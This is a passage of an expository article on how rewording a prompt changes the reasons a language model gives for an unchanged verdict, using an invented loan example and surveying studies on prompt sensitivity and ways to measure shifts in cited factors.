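# How prompt wording changes the reasons a language model gives for an unchanged verdict

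## The same verdict with different reasons

A large language model can approve or decline an application, grade a summary, or mark a statement true or false. The label, choice or score it returns is the verdict. If asked why, the model also writes a rationale, a passage that gives reasons for the verdict. Many studies have shown that rewording a request can change the verdict. Rewording can also change the reasons while the verdict stays the same, but researchers have studied this far less often.

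In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 2,400 a month, pays 900 of it towards debts, missed two payments last year, has spent eight months in the current job and holds 3,000 in savings. A lender gives the application to a model with two different prompts. Wording A is "Decide whether to approve or decline this application, and give your two main reasons." Wording B is "Should this applicant get the loan? Answer approve or decline, and name the two reasons that matter most." The model answers "decline" both times and gives the missed payments as one reason, but its other reason is the debt under wording A and the short time in the job under wording B.

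Neither rationale contains a false statement. Debt payments take 37.5% of the applicant's income, eight months is not long in a job, and a human loan officer might have given either pair of reasons. But an applicant who wants to know what to fix would conclude from one rationale that they should pay down the debt, and from the other that they should stay in the job and apply again next year. A rationale's cited factors are the features it names as reasons, and here one of the two has changed. Two responses that give the same verdict on the same case form a matched-verdict pair.

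### From prompt to rationale

The prompt is the text given to the model. In the loan example, it contains an instruction (decide on this application), a case (the five facts about the applicant) and an output format (one of two words, then two reasons). Many prompts also include a few solved examples. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar for how these pieces fit together. Each field of a case has a descriptor, a separator and a value. In "Monthly income: 2,400", the descriptor is "Monthly income" and the separator is a colon and a space. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose the capitals, the colon and the line breaks, but these choices add no information about the applicant.

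The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at zero, the software takes the most probable token. That token is added to the text and the calculation runs again. If the verdict comes first, "decline" is already in the text when the rationale begins, and every word of the rationale depends on the prompt, "decline" and the rationale's earlier words. If the reasons come first, the verdict depends on them. In both orders, every token depends on the prompt's wording, sometimes strongly. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), an analysis of how logits vary, found that the template around a question influenced the logits more than the question did.

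When a user asks a model for its reasons, the model generates them token by token, the same way it generated the verdict. It has no stored list of the factors that tipped the scores towards "decline". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says a model's strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word it writes, and are inscrutable to its developers. Researchers study these computations with separate tools, such as the circuit tracing that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says the explanations models give on request are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

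A rationale could carry information about what produced the verdict, because later tokens can draw on intermediate results from earlier ones, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Training may also help. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour came to describe it better than their training targets did, even though those targets stayed fixed while the behaviour changed. Faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the verdict, can't be determined from the rationale alone. For example, the debt might be the driver of the loan verdict, the factor that most affects it, even in the response that never mentions debt.

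### Three kinds of change

Wordings A and B differ only in the instruction. The lender could instead keep the instruction and reformat the input, for example by putting the five facts in a table or moving the savings to the top. The lender could also paraphrase the case, writing "was late with two payments last year" instead of "missed two payments last year".

Paraphrasing the case is the hardest of these to do without changing the meaning. A late payment is arguably milder than a missed one. "In the past twelve months" covers a different period from "last year", and the "only" in "only eight months in the job" adds an opinion. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tried to control for such changes by using synonym substitutions and changes of syntax that preserve the conditions under which a sentence is true, and tested 23 models on them.

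Published studies classify prompt changes differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) separates work on formatting, on simulated user errors such as typos, and on paraphrase. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) group their changes into word manipulation, padding with stray characters, added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. Some studies use "paraphrase" to mean rewording the instruction around an unchanged case, while others use it to mean rewording the question itself. The difference matters when studying a model's reasons, because rewording the case may make a fact about the applicant more prominent, whereas rewording the instruction leaves those facts unchanged.

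All three differ from running the identical prompt twice. A model may cite debt in one run and job tenure in the next, and the amount by which cited factors differ between such runs is the repeat baseline. The three also differ from adding or removing facts. If the lender deletes the line about savings, the model has a different case to assess, and ideally its reasons would change.

Studying the effects of wording requires a rule for telling a reworded case from a new one. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information. This rule works for exam questions, but a loan application has no answer key. A rewrite could also meet the rule and still shift the model's reasons, because the rule doesn't cover changes in emphasis.

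### How often the verdict survives

The best-known early evidence is about formatting. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and sampled ten equivalent formats for each, keeping the solved examples and their order fixed. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5 they searched 320 formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are best treated as historical. They also describe accuracy, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right.

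Some of that sensitivity may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that rigid answer-matching methods mark correct responses as wrong when they are phrased or formatted unexpectedly. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Human annotators then checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and for 73% of the questions the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. A question was excluded from that 73% if even one template gave a different result from the rest. But questions answered wrongly under every template were included even if the wrong answers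 differed, so the share of questions with the same answer throughout can be no higher than 73%.

Newer models still have this problem. Romanou and colleagues averaged the worst drop in accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 6.49 points under word-level changes such as typos, but only 0.38 points under paraphrase. For GPT-5 with reasoning set to minimal, it was 9.32 and 5.66 points, respectively. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figures combine the effect of the wording change with any variation that would have appeared from repeating the same prompt.

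*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did run the repeats. It studies language models used as judges, which label text that is often written by other models. This is close to the loan case because the output is a verdict from a short fixed list. The study tested 25 judges on 880 items, presenting each item under two instructions and keeping the item itself identical to the byte. One pair for factual accuracy was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge also received the same prompt a second time. The measure is the share of items with the same verdict across the two instructions, minus the share with the same verdict across identical prompts. When Claude Haiku rated summaries for coherence, it gave the same score to 79.2% of items across the two instructions and to 99.8% across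 identical prompts, a difference of −0.206.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Judges in the average | Change in agreement beyond repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy | 250 | yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preferred response of two | 130 | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| More relevant passage of two | 250 | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters, and after they accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded it. The averages exclude any judge whose agreement on identical prompts fell below 0.90, because such a judge has little agreement left for rewording to reduce. They saw this effect when they ran Haiku through an agent program that sent the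 items in batches, instead of through a direct connection. Its repeat agreement on coherence dropped from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though its verdicts had become less stable in every respect.

Coherence loses the most agreement partly because it has five possible scores. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the scale to high or low, the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. A two-way verdict like "decline" can likewise seem stable even when its probability changes considerably. If p is the probability of each verdict under one wording and q is its probability under the other, two runs on different wordings agree with probability Σpq, and two runs on the same wording agree with probability Σp² or Σq². Rewording therefore changes the expected agreement by Σpq minus the average of Σp² and Σq², which equals −½Σ(p − q)². If rewording moves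 the probability of "decline" from 0.95 to 0.75, that is a large shift in how the model treats the case, but the expected loss of agreement is only 0.04, and at temperature zero the verdict would not change at all.

This evidence has gaps. The judges include no OpenAI model, all the text is in English, and nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement. The last gap matters because in an earlier version, since withdrawn, one factuality template asked whether a response contained errors, so a judge that answered both instructions correctly appeared to change its verdict.

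Results on opinion questions are similar, though the controls are looser. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) took 200 questions on subjects such as technology and education, with five paraphrases of each, and had five models answer yes, no or neither at temperature zero. They measured how often the answers to a question's paraphrases matched the most common answer. The figure was 90% or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B. The models differ more on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Between original questions and their paraphrases, kappa was 0.665 for Claude, about 0.64 for DeepSeek and Gemini, 0.312 for LLaMA and 0.307 for GPT-3.5.

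It is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement is due to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad report no repeat runs, and temperature zero doesn't make up for that, because in JudgeSense, where nearly every judge ran at zero, agreement on identical prompts went as low as 0.630. One annotator checked the paraphrases, and some of them change the meaning of the original question. For example, one original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which could include rent and food. A model that answered those two differently might have been responding to the difference in meaning.

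### What a change of reasons might show

Carefully rewording the instruction usually doesn't change a plain either/or verdict. On factual accuracy, the 25 judges in JudgeSense kept their verdict on between 79% and 98% of items. Pairs of responses with the same verdict should therefore be easy to find. But Sclar and colleagues, Bellibatlu and colleagues, and Alhetelah and Ahmad measured only answers or accuracy, and didn't compare the reasons given when the verdict stayed the same. The opinion study even instructed its models to add no extra text.

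The figures in the loan example can't settle why the model's reasons changed while its verdict didn't. The model may have composed its rationale from the surface of the prompt, with little connection to whatever produced "decline". That is a natural suspicion, since only the phrasing changed. Other explanations are possible, for example that the model also weighed the facts differently, but not differently enough to change the verdict. The change in reasons needs explaining only if the cited factors differ by more than they would if the lender had sent wording A twice. This extra difference, measured in matched-verdict pairs, is the excess shift.

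## How to measure a change in the reasons

The lender ran each wording once, on one applicant, which is too little to show that the wording changed the reasons. To measure the excess shift, the lender would write several wordings, check that they mean the same, and run each one several times on many applications. The lender would then keep the pairs of responses that give the same verdict, turn each rationale into a list of factors, compare the lists, and subtract the repeat baseline. Each study in this section helps with part of this procedure, but none takes all of the steps, and most compare verdicts or answers, not reasons.

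### Checking that the wordings mean the same

If only the instruction changes, the lender has to check each pair of instructions only once, because the applications stay the same. For the 40 pairs in JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both instructions allowed the same answers, that neither reversed the meaning of an answer, and that both used the vocabulary of their task. Two instructions could pass all three checks and still ask for different judgements. Language models also approved every pair, but Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't count this as evidence, because the models had consulted the program that generated the prompts and hadn't judged the pairs as written.

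If the case changes, every rewrite needs its own check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts. Each prompt describes a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged, and the model must choose which to deal with first and explain why. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep the physical conditions, the numbers and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules.

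Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then judged each rewrite without seeing each other's answers. They checked whether it had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and changed the wording substantively. Li and colleagues dropped any rewrite that either model rejected on any of these points, without trying to repair it, which left 262. The researchers also read 50 rewrites themselves and found no changes of meaning, although a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of a few per cent.

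Four models then answered each accepted rewrite four times. Li and colleagues found no reliable change in how often the models chose the person or animal. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate went from 14.7% to 11.7%, and the 95% interval for the change included zero. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models tested, which is a weakness because a model may be more likely to give the same answer to two texts that it classifies as equivalent. The prompts asked for explanations too, but Li and colleagues compared only the choices across wordings.

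A rewrite can pass this check and still be unsuitable for a study of reasons. In one accepted pair, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The rewrite keeps the facts the same but mentions the painting before the dog, reversing the original order. This change in order could affect which facts the model cites.

Researchers also use human-written paraphrases. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) introduced an earlier example, ParaNLU, built from 1,000 reasoning problems. In most of them, the model has to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. Crowdworkers rewrote the problems, and one of the researchers checked every rewrite, leaving 7,782. A second researcher and two outside annotators rechecked a sample of 100, and agreement among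 all four was high (kappa of 0.81). The researchers considered automating the check with models that test whether one sentence implies another, but found them too strict.

They accepted a rewrite if it kept the correct answer, didn't contradict the rest of the problem and still fitted the situation. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is an acceptable paraphrase of "The man got a discount". This rule is reasonable for a study of answers, but a study of reasons would have to treat the two versions as different cases, because a model could cite the coupon as a reason and the original doesn't mention one.

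ParaNLU also gives a reason to be cautious about model-written rewrites, such as those in ProtectionBench. On three of its four datasets, the language model RoBERTa was more consistent across machine-written paraphrases than across human-written ones, which varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure. RoBERTa is now very old, and Srikanth and colleagues measured only whether its answers were right. Still, a lender who tests only rewrites that change little of the wording may conclude that a model is more stable than it is.

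Their consistency measure also shows how much can change while an average stays the same, as the averages in ProtectionBench did. If a model gets a share θ of a problem's paraphrases right, the chance that it gets two of them both right or both wrong is 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). A model with 80% accuracy overall could average anywhere from 0.68 to 1 on this measure. It would average 0.68 if it got 80% of the paraphrases right on every problem, and 1 if it got every paraphrase right on 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest.

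### Running each wording several times

The verdict and the reasons should come from the same response, because asking for reasons can change the verdict. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of Korean customer-support dialogues. When the models gave only a verdict, agreement between models from different companies averaged a kappa of 0.55 with Korean rubrics and 0.71 with English ones. When they wrote a rationale before the verdict, the averages rose to 0.64 and 0.78. Verdicts collected with one prompt and reasons collected with another may therefore not belong together.

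Each wording also needs several runs. In the same study, agreement on the verdict across three runs of an identical request ranged from a kappa of 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reasons could vary more, since a model that always declines an application can still give different reasons for declining it.

Running each wording once at temperature zero hides near ties between reasons. Suppose the model's second reason depends on a single token, and under wording A the probability is 0.52 for debt and 0.48 for job tenure. The response cites debt. If wording B reverses the two probabilities, the response cites tenure, and the second reason appears to have changed completely although each probability moved by only 0.04. This method can also miss a large shift, as it can with verdicts. If the probability of debt fell from 0.95 to 0.55, both responses would still cite debt.

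Repeated runs at a higher temperature would reveal both situations. ProtectionBench shows how much a single run can miss, though again only for verdicts. Li and colleagues ran each original prompt four times, and MiniMax M3 switched between the two options on about three quarters of the prompts.

### Turning rationales into lists of factors

The lender can't reliably replace the lists with a measure of how similar the two rationales are as texts, because similarly worded rationales can give different reasons, and the same reason can be worded in many ways.

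The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. Two such solutions resemble a matched-verdict pair, although Lee and colleagues weren't testing different wordings of a prompt. They counted two approaches as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, or set up or viewed the problem differently, for example through coordinates in one and pure geometry in the other. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators judging each pair. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, and Lee and colleagues settled the rest.

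They then compared these labels with two common measures of text distance. One is based on how many pairs of adjacent words the texts share. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers meant to represent a text's meaning. Both measures sometimes gave large distances between solutions with the same approach and small distances between solutions with different approaches. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently. Both measures gave a larger distance between them than between two solutions that used different methods with similar notation.

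Lee and colleagues found two reasons why both measures have trouble telling approaches apart. The first is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. The researchers scored each problem by how much of its vocabulary the solutions shared, and both measures did much worse on problems above the median of 61.2%. The second reason is that small rewrites, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

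Both problems would affect loan rationales. Two rationales might restate the income, the savings and the decision in the same words and differ only in a clause about debt or job tenure. Two others might both give the debt as the reason, but in entirely different words.

More elaborate measures, including one that splits each solution into steps, did little better. The measures could usually distinguish sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three. Lee and colleagues also examined a training method that rewards a model for varied text. Most of the added variety, 80.6%, came from solutions that shared an approach. After this training, 16 correct solutions from a small Qwen model contained an average of 1.5 approaches, down from 2.3.

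The lender therefore needs to identify the factors in each rationale. The main difficulty is synonyms. "Debt burden", "high monthly repayments" and "debt-to-income ratio" could all refer to the 900 a month that the applicant pays towards debts. If the lender counts them as separate factors, random variation in the model's terms will make identical prompts seem to produce different reasons, which can hide a real effect of wording. The lender will also find a false effect if wording A tends to produce "debt burden" and wording B "repayments" for the same reason. Categories that are too broad hide real differences. If debt and job tenure were both filed under "financial stability", the two rationales in the loan example would match exactly.

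One solution, which Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, is to make the model choose its factors from a fixed list of names. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model sort the results. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach, and it agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. With simple prompts, it had often separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting, so in the final prompt they listed differences to ignore and told it to merge groups when in doubt. A similar prompt could work for loan rationales, but a preference for merging would make small changes in the reasons harder to detect.

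Whoever sorts the rationales shouldn't know which wording produced them. They should also sort some rationales twice, because inconsistent sorting adds to the differences between lists. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) reports a similar check on a tool that scores the qualities of users' prompts. In the six tests that met all the study's criteria, deliberate edits to a prompt changed the relevant score 9 to 49 times as much as rescoring the same text did.

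Li and colleagues sorted explanations in matched-verdict pairs, but they compared models before and after post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions), not different prompt wordings. In 305 pairs where both versions chose the person or animal, GPT-5.6 Terra assigned each explanation to one of five categories by its main reason. The share that relied on a general rule, such as putting living beings before property, rose from 43.6% to 83.3% after post-training. So explanations can change a great deal while the choice stays the same. Because this method records only the main reason, it would miss other differences between the two loan rationales if the missed payments were the main reason in both.

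### Comparing the lists

The simplest comparison is the overlap between two lists, or Jaccard index, which is the number of factors in both lists divided by the number in either. For lists F and G, it is |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|. The two loan rationales cite three different factors and share one, the missed payments, so their overlap is 1/3, or 0.33.

That is hardly more than the average overlap of 0.30 that would result if the model picked two of the five facts at random each time. Also, a list of two reasons and a list of three can't overlap by more than 0.67, so every wording should ask for the same number of reasons.

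Overlap ignores the order of the reasons. If the model ranks them, the lender can also calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n reasons without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reason's positions in the two rankings.

Suppose the model ranks all five facts. Under wording A the order is missed payments, debt, job tenure, income, savings. Under wording B, debt and job tenure swap places. Each moves one position, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The top two factors in each ranking are the same ones given in the original rationales, which have an overlap of 0.33. The change looks much larger when the lender asks for only two reasons, because the swap is between second and third place.

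Which task is more stable can also depend on the measure. Pawar and colleagues had eight models recommend financial advisers based on 18 facts about a client, and rate the risk of prompts that each contained three or four risky passages. The models cited three factors each time. Given the same input, different models overlapped more in the factors they cited for risk ratings (0.729, against 0.676 for advisers), but agreed more on the order of shared factors for advisers (0.873, against 0.776). The overlap for risk ratings is less impressive than it looks, because two lists that each name three of the same four risks must share at least two, whereas two random choices of three facts from 18 would share half a fact on average.

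### Subtracting the repeat baseline

The excess shift is the mean overlap within a wording minus the mean overlap between wordings. Suppose the lender runs wordings A and B five times each on 100 applications. The verdict flips on 10 applications, so the lender sets them aside. On the other 90, all ten responses give the same verdict.

For each of these 90 applications, the five responses to wording A form ten pairs, and so do the five responses to wording B. Another 25 pairs combine a response to A with a response to B. The lender averages the overlaps for each application, and then across applications:

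| Pairs of responses | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Both from wording A | 0.74 |
| Both from wording B | 0.66 |
| One from each wording | 0.45 |

The mean overlap within a wording is (0.74 + 0.66)/2 = 0.70, and the overlap between the wordings is 0.45, so the excess shift is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The overlap between the wordings is 0.55 short of perfect agreement, but 0.30 of that difference also appears when the prompt doesn't change. Without the repeats, the lender might attribute the whole 0.55 to the wording.

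Two lists of two factors can have an overlap of only 0, 0.33 or 1. If every pair of lists shared at least one factor, an average overlap of 0.70 would mean that 55% of pairs from the same wording were identical, and an average of 0.45 would mean that 17.5% of pairs from different wordings were.

If each rationale cited a single factor, the expected excess shift for a case would be ½Σ(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of citing each factor under the two wordings. The expected loss of verdict agreement has the same formula, and both measures make large changes look small. With only two possible factors, the change in wording would have to move the probability of citing one of them by 0.5, for example from 0.75 to 0.25, to produce an excess shift of 0.25.

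As with verdicts, variation between responses to the same prompt limits how large an effect the lender can measure. If responses to the same wording had an average overlap of only 0.40, the excess shift couldn't exceed 0.40, so the lender should report this baseline as well as the difference.

To find out whether 0.25 could be due to chance, the lender can shuffle the labels A and B among the ten responses to each application and recalculate the excess shift many times. If shuffling rarely produces a value as high as 0.25, chance is an unlikely explanation. To estimate a margin of error, the lender should resample whole applications rather than individual pairs, because all the pairs from one application depend on the same ten responses. Li and colleagues went further and resampled the 34 scenarios underlying their prompts, because many of the prompts differ only in a detail such as the breed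 of dog.

Another way to ask the same question is whether the wording helps to predict the cited factor once the case and verdict are known. Information theory measures this help in bits, as the conditional mutual information:

I(F; W | C, V) = H(F | C, V) − H(F | C, V, W)

Here F is the cited factor, W the wording, C the case and V the verdict, and H is the uncertainty about F once the variables after the bar are known. Suppose the second reason is always either debt or job tenure, and the model cites debt in 75% of runs under wording A and 25% under wording B. If the lender uses both wordings equally often, the two reasons are equally likely to someone who doesn't know the wording, so their uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the wording reduces it to 0.81 bits, so the wording provides 0.19 bits of information about the reason. The remaining 0.81 bits come from variation between runs of the same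 prompt.

This version needs more data, because with one run per wording, each wording seems to predict its factor perfectly and the estimate is too high. It must also be calculated separately for each case. If wording A makes the model cite debt more often for some applicants and job tenure more often for others, the two effects can cancel out when the lender pools the applications.

### What is lost with the flipped verdicts

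The lender set aside the 10 applications whose verdicts flipped, so that a change in the reasons couldn't simply follow from a change in the verdict. But those 10 were probably the closest decisions, and most of the remaining 90 are clear ones. The lender measured the excess shift of 0.25 only on applications whose verdicts stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, so it may not hold for the others.

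The error could go in either direction. An applicant with heavy debts, missed payments and a new job gives the model several good reasons to decline, and it can switch between them without changing the verdict. The reasons might then vary more on clear cases than on close ones. But if wording B makes debt count for more, some applicants approved under A will be declined under B because of their debt. The lender has removed these cases, where the wording has most clearly changed how the model weighs the facts.

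The same problem affects comparisons between models. In ProtectionBench, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same option in all four runs on 263 of the 285 prompts, whereas MiniMax M3 did so on only 71. Calculating each model's excess shift from its own stable prompts would therefore compare the models on very different sets of prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which both models were stable and report how many were dropped for each model.

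The lender could instead keep the close applications and discard only the pairs of responses whose verdicts differ. Suppose the model declines an application in four of five runs under wording A and two of five under wording B. The declines alone provide six pairs within A, one within B and eight between the wordings. Close applications supply fewer pairs with matching verdicts than clear ones, so the lender should average within each application and verdict before averaging across applications, or the clear ones would dominate the result again.

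## Rewording the instruction

The lender can change several parts of the loan prompt's instruction without changing the application: the question, its tone, any role the model should play, the layout of the answer, and how many reasons to give and what to call them. Few studies directly test whether such changes alter the cited factors when the verdict stays the same. The closest ones group together responses with different verdicts, leave out the repeat baseline, or collect reasons without comparing them across wordings.

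### How the question is put

The model is asked for "your two main reasons" in wording A and "the two reasons that matter most" in wording B. It could treat these similar wordings as slightly different questions, reading A as a request for the usual grounds for declining a loan and B as a request for the facts that would change the decision.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, a study of database records. They had three models decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same item, and score how much each field, such as the camera's model name or sensor, contributed to the verdict. The models received every pair of records under three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason in steps, and the plain request with ten solved examples.

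They turned the scores into rankings and compared them with Kendall's tau, which is the share of field pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on the order of 80% of the pairs. A tau of 0 means they agree on half, as unrelated rankings would on average. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6 between prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B were often between 0 and 0.5.

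So the fields a model ranks highest can depend a lot on the prompt. It is less clear how much they change when the verdict stays the same, because Teofili and colleagues don't report excluding the records whose verdict flipped. ChatGPT-5 probably had few such records. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, was at least 0.93 on eight of the ten datasets, and a model that is nearly always right can't change its verdict often.

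Teofili and colleagues ran everything five times at temperature zero and found that their average scores varied by less than 5%. A bigger gap is that this doesn't show how much individual rankings changed between runs of the same prompt. The prompts also differ in more than wording, because the ten solved examples include explanations and a model could imitate the pattern of scores in them.

Studies that only reword the instruction have mostly looked at verdicts. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label how exposed work tasks are to automation. GPT-5.4 then wrote three paraphrases of the prompt, keeping every threshold and permitted value, and Gemini labelled 1,000 tasks again under each. It kept the original label, exposed or not exposed, on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of them. On a finer scale, the paraphrases' labels for a task were within one level of each other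 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% between each paraphrase and the original. GPT-5.4 wrote all three paraphrases, so they may share phrasing that the original lacks, which is a reason to be cautious about model-written rewrites. The original labelling also produced rationales, but the paraphrase check covered only the labels.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the models by tracing the internal connections that contribute most to a rating. One test changed "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence", and made similar changes for other tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one statement follows from another, the 200 strongest connections under the two wordings overlapped by 74.9%, compared with only 65% to 70% for two halves of the data under a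 single wording. Rewording therefore made little difference to how this model produced its ratings. The tracing didn't cover rationales, so the model could still have written different reasons for the same rating.

### Tone and role

Some prompts tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 social media posts to label as hate speech, offensive or normal. The models answered as each of 21 personas, such as a 15-year-old or an atheist, and listed the words that led to each label.

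The study measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among personas of the same type, such as different ages, GPT-OSS-120B had lower agreement on the listed words (0.71 to 0.76) than on labels (0.81 to 0.86). Qwen3-32B did not show this drop, with 0.65 to 0.68 on words and 0.52 to 0.66 on labels. Of all the persona types, political personas disagreed most about labels. For Mistral Medium, their alpha was 0.57, compared with at least 0.83 for every other type.

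Yang and colleagues reported labels and words separately, so these figures don't isolate pairs of responses with the same label. Their film review results come closer, because GPT-OSS scored 0.96 on labels across 12 personas but 0.72 on words. When the labels are almost unanimous, most of the disagreement about words must come from responses that gave the same label. The personas may not have caused that disagreement, because the models ran at their default settings, where the words can also vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues don't report how well repeated runs of one persona agreed on the words.

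Whether assigning a role counts as rewording is also debatable. A lender who tells the model to answer as a debt adviser has arguably asked a new question, and an adviser might reasonably focus on the repayments where a loan officer would mention the missed payments. Smaller changes may matter less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found no significant difference between three similar prompts in how well Qwen3-32B's explanations helped to predict its behaviour, although equally predictive explanations could still cite different factors.

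### The layout of the answer

Software that reads a model's answers usually needs them in a fixed layout, such as JSON, a standard format with labelled fields. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury tested whether rewording an instruction affects the verdict, the layout or both. Eight open models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object containing the category, a supporting phrase of five to ten words, and exactly three "trigger terms" that pointed to the category. The phrase and the terms had to be copied from the article.

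Maiti and Chowdhury wrote an original instruction and three paraphrases with identical requirements, and ran each one three times at a temperature of 0.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the category and the layout behaved very differently:

| Instruction | Same category as under the original | Contains readable JSON | Meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 98.6% | 50.3% |
| Paraphrase 1 | 94.1% | 31.2% | 0.7% |
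| Paraphrase 2 | 95.4% | 97.9% | 58.0% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 95.3% | 30.9% | 8.1% |

Chance variation can't explain the collapse under paraphrases 1 and 3, because 98.4% of articles got readable JSON in all three runs of the original. The category was the same in all three runs for 97.7% of articles. Any two of those runs must agree at least that often, so rewording lowered agreement on the verdict by at least two to four points. Llama 3 8B's layout also broke down under two paraphrases, while most of the other models kept producing readable JSON. Even with the original instruction, only 38.2% of Olmo 3 7B's answers contained readable JSON, and only 34.0% of articles got the same category in all three runs.

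The trigger terms are cited factors, so this experiment produced nearly everything needed to calculate an excess shift: several wordings, repeated runs, a verdict, and short lists of equal length. But Maiti and Chowdhury only checked that the terms were valid and didn't compare them between wordings. In the one matched-verdict pair they print, Qwen called an article "Sports" under both the original wording and paraphrase 1. Its terms were "Ryder Cup", "America's worst days" and "team competition" under the original, and "Ryder Cup", "US" and "golf" under the paraphrase. The lists share one of five distinct terms, an overlap of 0.2. They chose this article to illustrate a layout error, so it isn't a guide to how often the terms change.

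A layout error can also distort a study of reasons. If the lender's software discards every answer that breaks a rule, some wordings will lose far more answers than others. Under paraphrase 1, only about 28 of Qwen's 4,000 answers in each run would remain, and those might be about unusually simple articles. In the printed example, the error was a missing pair of brackets around the terms, which were still readable. The lender would do better to recover the reasons from faulty answers where it can and report how many answers each wording lost.

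### How many reasons, and in whose words

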